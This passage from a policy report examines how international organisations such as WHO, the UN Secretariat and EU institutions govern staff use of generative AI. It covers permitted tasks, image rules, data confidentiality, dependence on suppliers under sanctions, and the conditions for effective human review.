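The four tests also do not cover consent. Six entries forbid a use unless the people concerned agree to it, including analysis of staff performance data (UC005) and of staff communications (UC013). The tests address errors and leaks, but an accurate and secure analysis of someone's messages can still wrong them. An organisation should therefore establish whether it has the right to use the data before it applies the tests. But consent is a weak safeguard at work, because an employee on a one-year contract will find it hard to refuse a manager.

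### Two cases the list does not cover

Suppose a secretariat wants an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions with little instruction, to manage a shared mailbox where delegations send invitations and questions. The agent would file each message, draft a reply and send routine replies itself.

WHO allows AI to organise files (UC012) and answer support queries (UC028), but has no entry on an agent that does both and writes to governments. The tests apply to each part of the job separately. Filing is acceptable in a system approved for the mailbox's contents, because staff can move a misfiled message, but the agent should not be able to delete anything. Drafting is also acceptable if an official reads the draft. A person should send every reply that has any substance, because the reader is a government and nobody can recall the email. For example, an invitation to a conference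 in a disputed territory may look routine, but accepting it automatically could put the organisation on one side of the dispute. Acknowledging receipt needs only a fixed sentence, which ordinary software can send.

In the other case, which is real, citizens and companies send the European Commission thousands of complaints a year about national authorities that they believe have broken EU law. The Commission planned a tool called CHAI ("Complaints Handling with AI") to search for relevant sources and draft the replies. The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions, examined the plan in detail in the *Closing Note on the Strategic Initiative on how the European Commission decides*. The Commission assured the Ombudsman that case handlers would keep full control of the drafts.

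A reply to a complaint goes to someone outside the Commission, and the complaint may contain personal details or business secrets, so the Commission has to control the AI tool it uses. The Commission can correct a wrong reply only if somebody notices the error, and a complainant wrongly told that they have no case may give up.

Before the reply goes out, a case handler can quickly verify that a cited directive exists, but verifying that the complaint has no merit means working through the file again. The European Ombudsman points out that nobody can expect reviewers to repeat all of a system's reasoning, because the efficiency gains would disappear. It is therefore sensible to let the tool search for sources, but to let it draft a reply only after the case handler has recorded a view on the complaint.

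### Pictures and sound

WHO bans realistic AI-generated images of people, places and situations for both internal and external use. The ban applies regardless of audience size, labelling or careful review, probably because a convincing image can be shared without its caption and then serve as false evidence.

The United Nations procedure for peacekeeping, which took effect on 1 June 2026, addresses this concern by having staff judge whether a viewer could reasonably take the content for a depiction or recording of real people, voices, places or events. If staff are unsure, they must not use the content. They should imagine the viewer as "someone in a peacekeeping host country", who may have seen much less AI-generated content than a press officer in New York.

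The procedure sorts content into three categories:

- **Photorealistic content** is prohibited, even if the people and places are invented. Staff may not repost it in their official capacity either.
- **Non-realistic content**, such as cartoons and diagrams, is permitted with a clear label. Extra conditions apply to violence, displacement, protest and other sensitive topics. Staff may illustrate these with AI only where real images would put someone at risk, and only after consulting experts. The head of the department or mission must authorise the work beforehand and clear the result.
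- **Technical editing**, such as colour correction or noise reduction, is permitted if it does not mislead. A person must review the output.

These rules prohibit some helpful uses of AI. A photographer may not use AI to alter a witness's face to hide their identity, and must use framing, distance or silhouette instead.

The ban on photorealistic content has one exception, for virtual reality and other simulations in internal training. Only UN trainers may make and use this material, and they must label it persistently and keep it away from outsiders. Read literally, however, the workflow at the end of the procedure removes much of this exception, because it also puts training material through a question about sensitive topics, where photorealistic content on violence or protest is prohibited outright. A trainer might want a realistic simulation of an angry crowd at the gates of a camp, for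 example, but the workflow would prohibit it. The department should correct this before the procedure's review date of 1 June 2027.

Even so, the peacekeeping procedure settles questions that WHO's list leaves open. The same entry in WHO's list (UC33) allows avatars in videos and forbids realistic videos of people, so a lifelike avatar of an agency's head seems to be both allowed and forbidden. UN communications teams already produce avatars of their leaders. The peacekeeping procedure bans imitations of any identifiable person's likeness or voice, including those of UN personnel, so it clearly forbids such avatars.

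The European Commission, Parliament and Council have prohibited their press teams from using fully AI-generated images and videos in official communication, as heise online's *Authenticity offensive* reports. They still allow technical improvements under strict conditions. The ban would exclude even a labelled AI-generated cartoon, which WHO and the peacekeeping department accept.

Critics told Politico that the institutions could look paralysed in a fast-moving crisis and were missing a chance to demonstrate transparent use. The speed argument is weak, because a crisis team needs verified facts and real footage much more than synthetic pictures. The transparency argument is better, because a blanket ban gives other public bodies no example of good labelling to copy. But the ban is easy to enforce, whereas the peacekeeping test requires someone to predict what a stranger will believe.

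### Principles for civil servants and evaluators

Rules for text are usually looser. *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly*, published by Australia's Digital Transformation Agency in October 2025, is typical of a good short rule (DTA, 2025). The agency asks government staff to protect privacy and government information, assess outputs critically, and be able to explain and take ownership of their work. The only flat prohibition is on letting generative AI make final decisions on government advice, services or outputs.

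A rule that officials must make the final decision does not limit how much AI contributes before that point. An official may ask a chatbot for three options, adopt the one it recommends and sign the advice. The official has then made the final decision, although the chatbot may have done most of the analysis.

Individual departments set more detailed rules. The Australian Department of Finance tells staff to discuss with their managers which tasks they must not give to AI, and keeps a register of each team's approved use cases. Staff who want to use AI with personal, protected or classified information must register the use unless it has already been approved. The choice of tool depends on the classification of the data, not on the task, according to IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules*.

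The department's disclosure rules are worded so generally that they can conflict. Staff need not disclose the use of AI in routine drafting if a colleague has reviewed and approved the text. They must disclose it if the content "could reasonably be mistaken for human-generated", particularly when it mentions real people, places or events. Almost any competent AI draft could be mistaken for a person's work, so the first rule exempts a reviewed and approved briefing on a minister's visit from disclosure, while the second requires it.

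Some guidance is more general still. The AI Playbook of the UK Government has ten principles, starting with "You know what AI is and what its limitations are". The UN's evaluators, who judge whether programmes achieved their aims, have five ethical principles, which the United Nations Evaluation Group approved at its annual meeting as a reference document (UNEG, 2025). The document also gives the rationale for a fuller protocol. The evaluators are right to want one, because an evaluator with 300 interview transcripts needs to know whether AI may sort the answers by theme, and principles alone do not settle that.

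### Tasks reserved to people

Some tasks should stay with people even if a tool appears to pass all four tests. As of December 2025, only staff at the European Ombudsman's office take decisions, make recommendations, judge whether a complaint is admissible, determine outcomes and prioritise complaints. They may use AI to improve the style of drafts, research EU and national law, and summarise large documents.

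The office was right to treat the last item, sorting the queue of complaints, as a decision, even though it looks like clerical work. A complaint at the bottom may wait for months, and by then the complainant may have lost the job or grant at issue. However, an AI summary that leaves out one important letter can also change an outcome, so the office's line between clerical work and decisions is imperfect.

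WHO's list also bars staff from automating performance reviews (UC011), and WHO requires human oversight of clinical decisions (UC39) and mental health diagnoses (UC42). A secretariat writing its own list would add appointments, dismissals, discipline, refugee status and eligibility for aid, all of which affect fundamental rights, and anything that commits the organisation to a position between member states.

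EU case law also supports such a list. An institution may delegate only technical assessments or clearly defined executive powers, and it must be able to review their use strictly against objective criteria. It may not delegate wide discretion, which involves policy choices. The Ombudsman suggests that using a powerful AI system which materially influences decisions may amount to delegating such discretion. The comparison is imperfect, since the cases concern powers handed to other bodies, and software holds no legal powers. Any secretariat can still ask whether somebody could write down in advance what a correct answer would look like. This is possible when checking that an invoice matches an order, but not when choosing between two peace envoys.

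Rules on which tasks are reserved for people often fail to distinguish concerns about accuracy from the need for accountability. If an organisation reserves a task only because AI makes too many mistakes, it should reconsider as the tools improve, which they are doing quickly. Better tools are not a reason to reconsider when the task is reserved because someone must give reasons for the result and answer for it. For example, a dismissed employee is entitled to a decision from a person with the authority to make it, even if a model would have reached the same conclusion.

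The drawback of this position is that human decision-makers are slow and inconsistent. If a tool were more accurate than they are, some people would suffer from errors that it would have avoided. An organisation can still get some of the benefit of AI by using it to look for likely mistakes in decisions that people have already made, as long as another person then reopens the case.

### The disputed middle

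Recruitment screening, which has no entry in WHO's list, shows why the rule "AI assists, people decide" gives little guidance. Recruiters read the applications that a tool recommends and have little reason to open the rest. They can catch a wrong recommendation at interview but are unlikely to notice a wrong rejection. Permission should therefore depend on whether the tool can add or remove candidates. Software that searches rejected applications for overlooked candidates can only add names, and a recruiter will check each of them. Software that removes names in effect decides someone's access to work, and a person should make that decision.

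Deciding which parts of policy advice AI may do is harder. WHO lets staff use AI to draft briefing notes, carry out critical analysis and find risks they had not considered (UC004). The worry is that AI will influence the advice, because whoever writes the first draft chooses the options, and an official who polishes the sentences may never notice that one is missing. In Health Tech World's *WHO paper sets out emerging challenges and opportunities in health AI*, Sameer Pujari, who leads WHO's work on AI, warns that the use of AI in health policy is spreading before most institutions can control it. The WHO paper recommends impact assessments and checks of a tool's maturity before governments deploy AI in this work.

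An easier safeguard is to have officials write down the options and a provisional view before asking the model to criticise them. The model can then contribute ideas without deciding how the question is framed. This takes longer than starting from an AI draft, so an office under pressure will be tempted to skip it.

Political reporting means the confidential assessments that a mission or country office sends to headquarters about a government, an armed group or a negotiation. The input is often secret, and much of the evidence is what the author remembers, such as a minister's tone when answering a question, which a reviewer in New York cannot check. AI may reasonably summarise public speeches and local news for the author, in an approved tool, but somebody who has met a party's representatives should judge what that party intends. The peacekeeping procedure does not cover political reporting,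 because it applies to images, video and sound and excludes the drafting of text. A mission therefore needs its head's authorisation for an AI drawing of displaced families but not for an AI-written analysis of why they fled, even though the analysis is more likely to influence what the Security Council does.

Evaluation is probably the easiest of the four to divide between AI and staff. A model can do the slow work of sorting thousands of pages by theme, and an evaluator can check the result by reading a sample. The evaluator should still decide whether a programme worked, since that judgement may determine whether it continues. The evaluation may also be less independent if evaluators assess progress reports with the same model that programme managers used to write them, because the model may miss what it left out of the reports.

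### Where lists and principles fail

When the rules on AI use are set out in a list, anyone can see a breach. The European Commission's 2023 *Guidelines for Staff on the Use of Online Available Generative Artificial Intelligence* set out five rules, one of which forbade staff to copy AI output directly into public documents. In November 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to the Ombudsman that a Commission reply to a request for documents contained at least one link generated with ChatGPT. According to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*, the Commission answered that it had clear guidelines, updated that May, and that there was always human oversight. A single link was enough for outsiders to test compliance with the 2023 rule, but they have no comparable way to test whether oversight took place.

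The same guidelines show how quickly specific rules become outdated. They told staff not to rely on public chatbots for urgent work because the services were slow and sometimes unavailable. They also listed Bard among the best-known tools, and Google dropped that name within a year. By late 2025 the Commission had many guidance documents. Le Borgne's *I would like access to Guidelines for staff*, a public request for documents, obtained ten of them, including guides for managers and guides on procurement and open-source software. Specialists may welcome this detail, but most staff will not read it.

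WHO's list also has faults. None of its entries mentions AI agents. The entry on procurement (UC030) has the same text in both columns, so WHO both allows and forbids using AI to manage suppliers. Judging by the explanation, WHO probably meant to forbid negotiating contracts without human oversight. Other entries forbid things that were always misconduct, such as fabricating research data (UC025). These entries are correct, but they do not help an honest researcher with a hard case.

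Principles stay useful much longer than lists. "Assess outputs critically" will still apply when new tools have replaced today's products. But two sensible officials can apply it to the same task and reach opposite answers without either breaking a rule. The best arrangement combines a short list of examples, the tests behind them, and a default for anything the list omits. The peacekeeping procedure comes closest, since it states its test, gives examples, identifies whom staff should ask, and rules out use in cases of doubt.

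Neither approach deals well with combinations of permitted steps. Suppose a manager at WHO uses an approved tool to find trends in performance data with staff consent, as the list appears to allow. Another prompt turns the trends into a draft report on each employee, and the manager reads the drafts, changes a few words and signs them. The list seems to permit each step, but together they come close to automating performance reviews, which WHO forbids.

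Errors also accumulate along such a chain. Suppose AI transcribes a meeting, summarises the transcript, turns the summary into a briefing note and condenses the note into talking points. If each step keeps 95 per cent of the points accurate, and the errors are independent, only about 81 per cent are still accurate after all four steps (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81). Someone who compared each output only with the previous one would find it 95 per cent accurate. When one AI output feeds another, an organisation can limit these errors by assessing the whole chain as one use case and having a person compare the final output with the original material.

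## Conditions on data, suppliers and legal immunity

Most generative AI tools run on their suppliers' computers, so an official who asks for a summary of a document sends that document to the supplier. A strict ban on sharing confidential material with outsiders would therefore rule out nearly all commercial tools. Organisations usually permit these tools under an enterprise agreement, a contract that limits how the supplier may store and use the organisation's data.

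Approval depends on more than what a tool does. Entry UC021 in WHO's list (Pujari, 2026) allows staff to use Microsoft's Copilot to transcribe and summarise WHO's own meetings, but not Otter.ai or Fireflies.ai, although all three products do much the same job.

### One confidential note

Suppose a political officer at a UN mission has a twelve-page confidential note about ceasefire talks and wants a one-page version for a senior colleague. The note names two people who secretly carry messages between the parties.

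The officer should start with the note's classification. The Secretariat classifies documents as unclassified, confidential or strictly confidential, depending on how much damage disclosure could do. A workable rule would allow any approved tool for unclassified documents, only tools under an enterprise agreement for confidential ones, and only systems the organisation runs itself for strictly confidential ones. The summary and the chat history need the same classification as the note. Staff easily forget the history because the software saves it automatically.

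Contracts vary, but these terms are typical:

| Point | Public chatbot, personal account | Tool under an enterprise agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Processing | Wherever the supplier has capacity | In regions that the contract names, sometimes with exceptions |
| Storage | In the officer's own account, on terms the supplier can change | For a fixed period, with deletion when the contract ends |
| Training | Often allowed unless the user opts out | Normally forbidden |
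| Supplier's staff | May read conversations to check safety or quality | May read them only for purposes in the contract |
| Demands from authorities | The supplier responds, and the organisation may never hear of it | The supplier must tell the organisation if the law allows |

The ban on training is probably the most valuable of these terms. If the note entered a training set, nobody could reliably remove it from the finished model, which might later reproduce parts of it for a stranger. A customer can't easily check that the supplier keeps its promise, but a supplier that broke it would risk losing its business clients.

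Restricting where a supplier processes data can rule out most of its AI services. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs in February 2026 that the company's cloud offers around 10,000 AI services, of which 1,800 run on models based in the UK (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). A customer who insisted on processing in the UK would lose more than four-fifths of them. Milward also pointed out that customers can add their own encryption. This protects stored files well, but the supplier's server normally has to decrypt text before a model can summarise it.

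A contract with a supplier cannot protect data from an intruder who logs in as an official. Simulated phishing attacks deceived 32 per cent of the Secretariat's users in the first half of 2025, compared with 11 per cent in 2024, and officials told ACABQ that AI had increased the risk. If an AI assistant can search an official's whole mailbox, an intruder could use it to find, for example, every message about a ceasefire instead of looking for them one by one.

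### The names in the note

The United Nations' 2024 data protection bulletin applies to the note because the note identifies people. The head of each department or mission is normally its data steward, who is responsible for complying with the bulletin and needs at least one of seven legal bases to process personal data. Consent is one, but the mission could hardly ask the two messengers for it. It would more likely rely on the need to carry out a mandate from member states. That basis is broad, but the processing must still be necessary, and an AI summary is often only convenient.

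The data must also be relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. The model can summarise the talks just as well without the names, so the officer could quickly meet this condition by replacing them with "A" and "B" before using the tool. Other details in the note might still identify the messengers, so the officer should look for those too.

Any use of AI to process data covered by the bulletin requires a data impact assessment, however small the use or low the risk. Taken literally, this would include asking a chatbot to shorten an email that mentions a colleague, so it is more sensible to read the rule as requiring one assessment for each use case. The data impact assessment addresses many of the same issues as an AI impact assessment, and should also consider the option of not processing the data at all.

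The bulletin sets two slightly different standards for transferring data outside the UN. One section allows a transfer only if the recipient protects the data at least as well as the bulletin's principles require. A later section sets the standard as "reasonable efforts" by the data steward to ensure this. Under either standard, the steward can use a standing agreement with the supplier, such as an enterprise agreement with strong enough terms. An official who accepts a public chatbot's standard terms has not made reasonable efforts.

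The bulletin leaves out much confidential material. It covers non-personal information only if the context could put people at risk, such as a report that a certain village is hiding deserters. It would usually not cover a government's secret negotiating position on fishing quotas, which the classification rules have to protect instead. An organisation that relies on its privacy officer alone to approve AI tools will therefore overlook some of its most sensitive files.

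### Contractors and their tools

A consultant may work on a personal laptop with a personal AI subscription, which the organisation's enterprise agreement doesn't cover. WHO's workplace guidance therefore requires the terms of reference, which define a contractor's work, to include an agreement on AI use. This is the right time to agree on it, because the organisation can still choose someone else or provide its own account.

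Contracts should set specific conditions on AI use, because a clause such as "AI may be used responsibly" is useless. For a consultant who will analyse 300 interviews, the terms should specify which tool and account to use and whether the transcripts may be entered with names attached, and should require the data to be deleted when the work ends. They should also cover subcontractors, since a research firm may send the recordings to a transcription company unknown to the organisation.

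The Secretariat's bulletin supports this approach by defining anyone who processes data on a data steward's behalf as a data processor, whether or not they are on the staff. The rule affects many people because contractors make up 59 per cent of the workforce in the Secretariat's technology office, according to ACABQ, compared with an industry average of 55 per cent. The Secretariat plans to reduce their number, partly to save money. In the meantime, contractors who may work for another client next year will do much of the setup and maintenance of the official tools.

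### What inviolability covers

The 1946 Convention makes the UN's archives inviolable "wherever located", which covers a note on a supplier's server as well as one in a filing cabinet in New York. But the supplier is an ordinary company with no immunity. If it is American, a US court can order it to hand over data, including, under the CLOUD Act of 2018, data it controls in other countries. Storing the note in a Frankfurt data centre therefore doesn't protect it from such an order.

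The UN would have strong grounds to object to such an order, because the United States has joined the Convention. But it can object only if it knows about the order, and a court can sometimes forbid the supplier to tell the customer. The contract should at least require the supplier to tell the court that the data belong to an organisation with immunity. It should also state that prompts, answers and logs are the organisation's documents. Otherwise a supplier could argue that its logs are its own business records, not part of the organisation's archives.

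Milward told the Business and Trade Committee that Microsoft would defend its government customers in US courts "all the way to the extreme end". An international organisation is not a government, so it should have this promise written into its own contract. Charlie Maynard, one of the MPs, objected that the US government has more power over Microsoft than anyone else does. His objection is much stronger when that government forbids Microsoft to supply a service at all than when it demands documents, because Microsoft can contest a demand for documents before complying.

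The inviolability of an organisation's archives gives little help if a government stops a company from supplying the software that opens and searches them. Inviolability prevents a state from seizing the archives, but it does not oblige the company to keep the organisation as a customer. The files can therefore become hard to use even if the government never touches them.

### The International Criminal Court

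The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which is independent of the UN, tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and other grave crimes. The United States is not a member. On 6 February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan. Americans and American companies may not provide financial, material or technological services to a sanctioned person. Violators risk up to twenty years in prison. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to a Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service, according to JusticeInfo's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*.

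Microsoft acknowledged that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official, but said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. Its president, Brad Smith, repeated the denial to Politico, according to Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC*. Microsoft's written statement does not specify who disconnected the account, but Milward told the Business and Trade Committee that the ICC had made the decision, since customers switch their own users on and off. The court has said little in public and did not answer JusticeInfo's questions.

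The reports and the denials are compatible on the main facts, which are that one official lost an account after the sanctions and the rest of the court kept its services. The dispute is about who disabled the account and how freely they did so. This matters less to other organisations than it might seem, because either Microsoft, a supplier, cut off a senior official of an international court, or sanctions from a non-member state led the court to cut off its own prosecutor.

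The court depended on American companies for much more than email. In 2022 it signed a five-year, $2.5 million contract with Relativity, a Chicago company whose software stores and analyses evidence. The court's online portal for submitting information about crimes uses AI to help staff sort the submissions. The prosecutor's office also worked with Microsoft on a wider project to manage evidence. Moving years of evidence without losing the record of who handled it takes far longer than replacing a mailbox.

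To prepare, the court backed up evidence and confirmed on 31 October 2025 that it would replace Microsoft Office with openDesk, an open-source office suite from a company owned by the German state. By September 2026 it no longer used Microsoft's software, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026), which relays the Financial Times. The court had also paid staff months in advance in case sanctions disrupted its payroll.

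On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the whole International Criminal Court. *'Piece by piece'* (Quell, 2026) reported that the sanctions cut the court off from American technology companies and gave those companies six months to end their business with it. But the US Treasury issued several exemptions the same day, including General License 14, which authorises "certain transactions" related to telecommunications and enterprise software, according to *October 9, 2026* (Mr. Sanctions, 2026). *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (Sputnik, 2026) reports that American companies may continue to supply, develop and maintain the court's enterprise software with no end date. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it is relaying a report from the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant, and the licence's title is consistent with that report.

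So the technological break was much less complete than first reported. A State Department spokesperson told the Dutch newspaper that sanctions often include exemptions when these suit American economic and security interests. This partly supports Milward's argument to the MPs that the United States has little reason to cut off customers of one of its greatest exports. But the court's software now depends on a permission that the US Treasury can withdraw, and the US government has vowed to dismantle the court.

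European suppliers alone did not solve the problem. *Америка бьет по Европе* (CNews, 2026) reported that in September 2026, before the sanctions on the whole court, the Dutch cloud and secure email company ProcoliX gave up its contracts with the ICC for fear of American penalties. A European company may have American customers, use American software or need a bank that deals in dollars. Some companies also go further than sanctions require, because ending one contract costs them less than finding out exactly what the law allows.

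The EU could respond with its Blocking Statute, which can forbid European companies to comply with another country's sanctions. The Dutch foreign minister called it the "nuclear option", according to Quell. *The Clock Is Ticking* (Reboul, 2026) urges the European Commission to activate it promptly, before the American licence expires, presumably meaning the six-month period for ending business and not the software licence. The statute would give suppliers a legal reason to stay, but it could also force a company with offices on both continents to break either European or American law.

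The UN is in a stronger position than the ICC, because the United States is a member, hosts its headquarters and has joined the 1946 Convention. But the Convention does not guarantee that any particular company will sell software to the UN.

### Nineteen days without a model

A government can also interrupt a service even when it has no dispute with the customer. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which restrict the technology that companies may supply to foreigners. The models were available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

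An organisation that had built a tool on one of these models would have lost the use of it for nineteen days. That would be a nuisance with a drafting assistant, but it could be dangerous with a tool that sorts urgent messages from field staff, especially if the organisation had already reassigned the people who used to sort them.

An office can connect another model quickly, but the new model may make different mistakes. Tests of one model's summaries of Arabic witness statements, for example, do not show how reliable another model's summaries would be. The office should therefore choose a substitute in advance, test both models on the same documents, and include the substitute in the impact assessment. Staff also need to be able to do the most urgent work by hand.

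### What the auditors want to know

Before the June order, the UN's external auditors, the Board of Auditors, had considered that the Secretariat needed a wider range of technology contractors to reduce its risks. The Board, made up of the heads of three national audit offices, recommended a comprehensive assessment of dependence on single suppliers, according to ACABQ. In February 2026, ACABQ agreed that the Secretariat should reduce this dependence. The committee expects the next progress report to identify where the Secretariat relies on individual suppliers, what the risks are and what it is doing about them. It also wants the Secretariat to try harder to find suppliers, including in developing countries.

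The Secretariat says it has negotiated successfully with its main suppliers and is looking at alternatives. It plans to submit its next report in autumn 2027. ACABQ was not convinced by this timetable and recommended presenting the report at the first part of the General Assembly's resumed session, in early 2027. The earlier date is better because a department that signs a three-year contract before anyone has assessed its dependence on suppliers may be unable to act on the findings until 2029 or 2030.

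Saving money can work against diversification. The Secretariat is preparing a common software catalogue with the UN Development Programme to identify leading suppliers and negotiate better prices based on the number of users across the UN system. Suppliers give their largest discounts to customers who buy a lot from them. If thirty organisations accept the same supplier's discount, they will all face the same outages, and the same price increase when the contract ends. The negotiators could limit this risk by asking for short renewal periods, data export in common formats and help with moving to a competitor.

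### Four ways to depend less

| Remedy | Cost | Capability | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted open-weight model | High fixed cost, low cost per extra user | Somewhat behind the best commercial models | High: no supplier can withdraw the installed copy |
| Shared UN platform | Spread across organisations | Depends on its models and engineers | High for the UN, lower for each organisation |
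| Several commercial suppliers | Extra contracts, testing and training | The best available | Good against one company's failure, poor against one government's order |
| European public alternatives | Migration and retraining | Good for office work, but a separate AI model may be necessary | Less exposure to US law, but not none |

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters have been published by its developer, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. If the UN ran such a model itself, the officer's note would never have to leave the UN's own computers, and nobody could cancel the model from abroad. The Secretariat could host the model in its central data centres in Valencia and Brindisi, which ACABQ says it combines with approved public cloud services used by more than 40 of its entities.

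The best open-weight models are some months behind the best commercial ones. This gap hardly matters for writing a one-page summary, but it may matter for an AI agent working on a long task. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. Running one in Valencia sends no data to China, but some member states would object, and a model may reflect its developer's slant on disputed territories or human rights. A secretariat should test for such slant in models from any country, including the United States.

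Whether self-hosting is cheaper than buying licences depends mostly on the number of users. Suppose a self-hosted system costs $1.5 million a year for hardware, electricity and engineers, and a commercial licence costs $240 per user per year. The two cost the same at 6,250 users. Licences for the 21,000 users of the Secretariat's chat would cost about $5 million a year, so the Secretariat could save money by self-hosting even if it needed twice the hardware and staff. An agency with 800 staff would pay only $192,000 a year for licences and could not justify its own system on cost.

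Small agencies therefore have the most to gain from a shared platform. It would also keep the data inside the UN system, where the organisations using it have their own legal immunities. But a security breach could expose several agencies at once, and the refugee agency has good reason to keep its files from staff at other agencies. The platform would therefore need separate storage and access rules for each organisation. The UN's existing plans for shared data centres and digital services are at an early stage, and the officials in charge have no savings to report yet.

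Using several suppliers would have worked well in June 2026, when the order affected one company's models, but it works badly if all the suppliers are subject to the same government. If two suppliers each had a 2 per cent chance of failing in a given month, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing that month would be only 0.04 per cent. But a single sanctions order could stop both on the same day, so their failures would not be independent. At least one of the substitutes should be outside that government's reach, or already on the organisation's own servers.

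European governments are testing public alternatives, but mostly for ordinary office software. Switzerland is piloting open-source replacements for Microsoft 365 at a cost of about $11 million, according to TechSpot's *Switzerland is paying $11 million to stop using Outlook and Teams* (2026). *Switzerland edges away from Microsoft with OpenDesk trial* (Kobie, 2026) gives sovereignty and resilience as the reasons. The Netherlands is testing its own system and expects a first release at the end of 2027, according to *US sanctions force The Netherlands off Microsoft* (Haslam, 2026). An organisation that moves its documents to openDesk but sends them to an American model for summaries still partly depends on American suppliers.

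Milward told the Business and Trade Committee about Microsoft's Azure Local, which can run some types of work without a connection for a time. This would help during a short interruption, but the customer would still depend on Microsoft for updates and support.

The UN would do best to keep commercial tools for unclassified work, where capability and price matter most, and run an open-weight model on a shared platform for confidential documents. That model could also take over essential unclassified work in an emergency. The UN should test this arrangement by switching off access to its main AI supplier for a day and recording which tasks stop, because contracts and inventories may not show that, for example, a payroll spreadsheet now depends on a chatbot.

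## Making human review effective

Organisations mostly rely on human review to catch errors in AI output, such as a wrong summary. A good contract protects an organisation's data but does not prevent these errors. In human review, a person checks a particular output before anyone uses it. This is one part of human oversight, which covers all the arrangements by which people decide whether to use an AI system, monitor it, correct it and stop it.

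### What the rules require

Under the principle on human autonomy and oversight in the UN's 2022 Principles, people should be able to oversee a system's overall activity, decide whether, when and how to use it in a particular situation, and override its decisions. As a rule, UN organisations should not let AI make life-and-death decisions or other decisions that affect people's fundamental rights. The principle does not specify who should oversee the system, how much time they need or how to tell whether they are doing it well.

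Article 14 of the EU AI Act is more detailed, although it covers only high-risk systems and will not apply to stand-alone ones until December 2027. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text, under which suppliers must design these systems so that overseers can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny
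- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can do some of the worst damage.

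An inspector can check a stop button by pressing it, but it is much harder to verify that an overseer is aware of automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it remains difficult to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer recognises the bias.

People can oversee an AI system at several points. An official can approve each output before anyone uses it (a human in the loop). A supervisor can monitor the running system without reading every output, for example by tracking the rate of corrections and complaints (a human on the loop). Senior managers can decide whether the system should run at all.

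Different kinds of review catch different problems. An official who reads one meeting summary may correct a remark that the tool gave to the wrong speaker. A supervisor who compares hundreds of summaries can see that this happens to women twice as often as to men, a pattern that no single summary shows. Managers should decide whether the organisation records informal meetings at all. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends several layers of oversight, in which some people correct single outputs, others look for patterns and redesign the system, and others enforce rules and contracts. The UN spokesperson's statement that there is always a human in the loop describes only the first of these layers.

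### When review works

Assigning a reviewer achieves little without the right working conditions. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adopts four conditions from research by Sterz and colleagues. Overseers need a means of intervening, the information to evaluate the system's decisions, the freedom to override them, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS adds that organisations must allow enough time. An official who checks AI output therefore needs to understand the case, and needs time to examine it, authority to reject the output, and a reason to check carefully. An organisation can test all of these, and the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests many ways to do so.

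A reviewer who understands the case can notice when a fluent text is wrong. In *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in the UK public sector, a participant described a social worker who used Copilot to summarise an assessment. The summary said something completely different from the assessment, and her client might have received the wrong care plan if she had not read the summary. A colleague who saw only the summary would probably have approved it.

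The software's explanations are a poor substitute for this knowledge. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians read short case notes and chose antidepressants for the patients. Their accuracy fell significantly when they received wrong recommendations with simple, easily understood explanations. To test reviewers' understanding, managers can have them decide cases without the tool and compare their answers with a specialist's. Repeating the test every few months would also show whether reviewers are losing their skills.

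Time is the easiest condition to test. A manager can have an experienced colleague check twenty outputs thoroughly, then multiply the average time by the daily volume. If a proper check takes twelve minutes and the reviewer receives sixty outputs a day, the work would take twelve hours, so the reviewer cannot be checking them all properly. The EDPS suggests setting a maximum workload for each shift and giving reviewers no other tasks while they review.

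Reviewers may have the formal authority to override a system but be unable to use it in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could override the result, but the EDPS reports that they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. An organisation should check how often its reviewers reject an output and what happened to the last reviewer who did. The EDPS also recommends letting reviewers halt the whole system if they suspect a wider fault, without risk of reprisal, a protection that matters particularly to those whose contracts are up for renewal.

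Even reviewers with knowledge, time and authority may have no reason to check carefully. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared the income that welfare recipients had declared with tax data and issued debt notices where the two differed. Employees were formally responsible for validating the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, partly because internal targets prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy.

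An organisation cannot tell from a low rejection rate whether reviewers are paying attention. Reviewers will reject 2 per cent of outputs if 2 per cent are wrong and they catch every error, but also if 10 per cent are wrong and they catch one in five. The organisation can distinguish between these situations by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers find, which the EDPS recommends wherever it would not affect the public or the reviewers' performance. A useful estimate requires a fair number of planted errors. If reviewers find 30 out of 50, their estimated catch rate is 60 per cent, with a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points.

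### Experiments on reviewers

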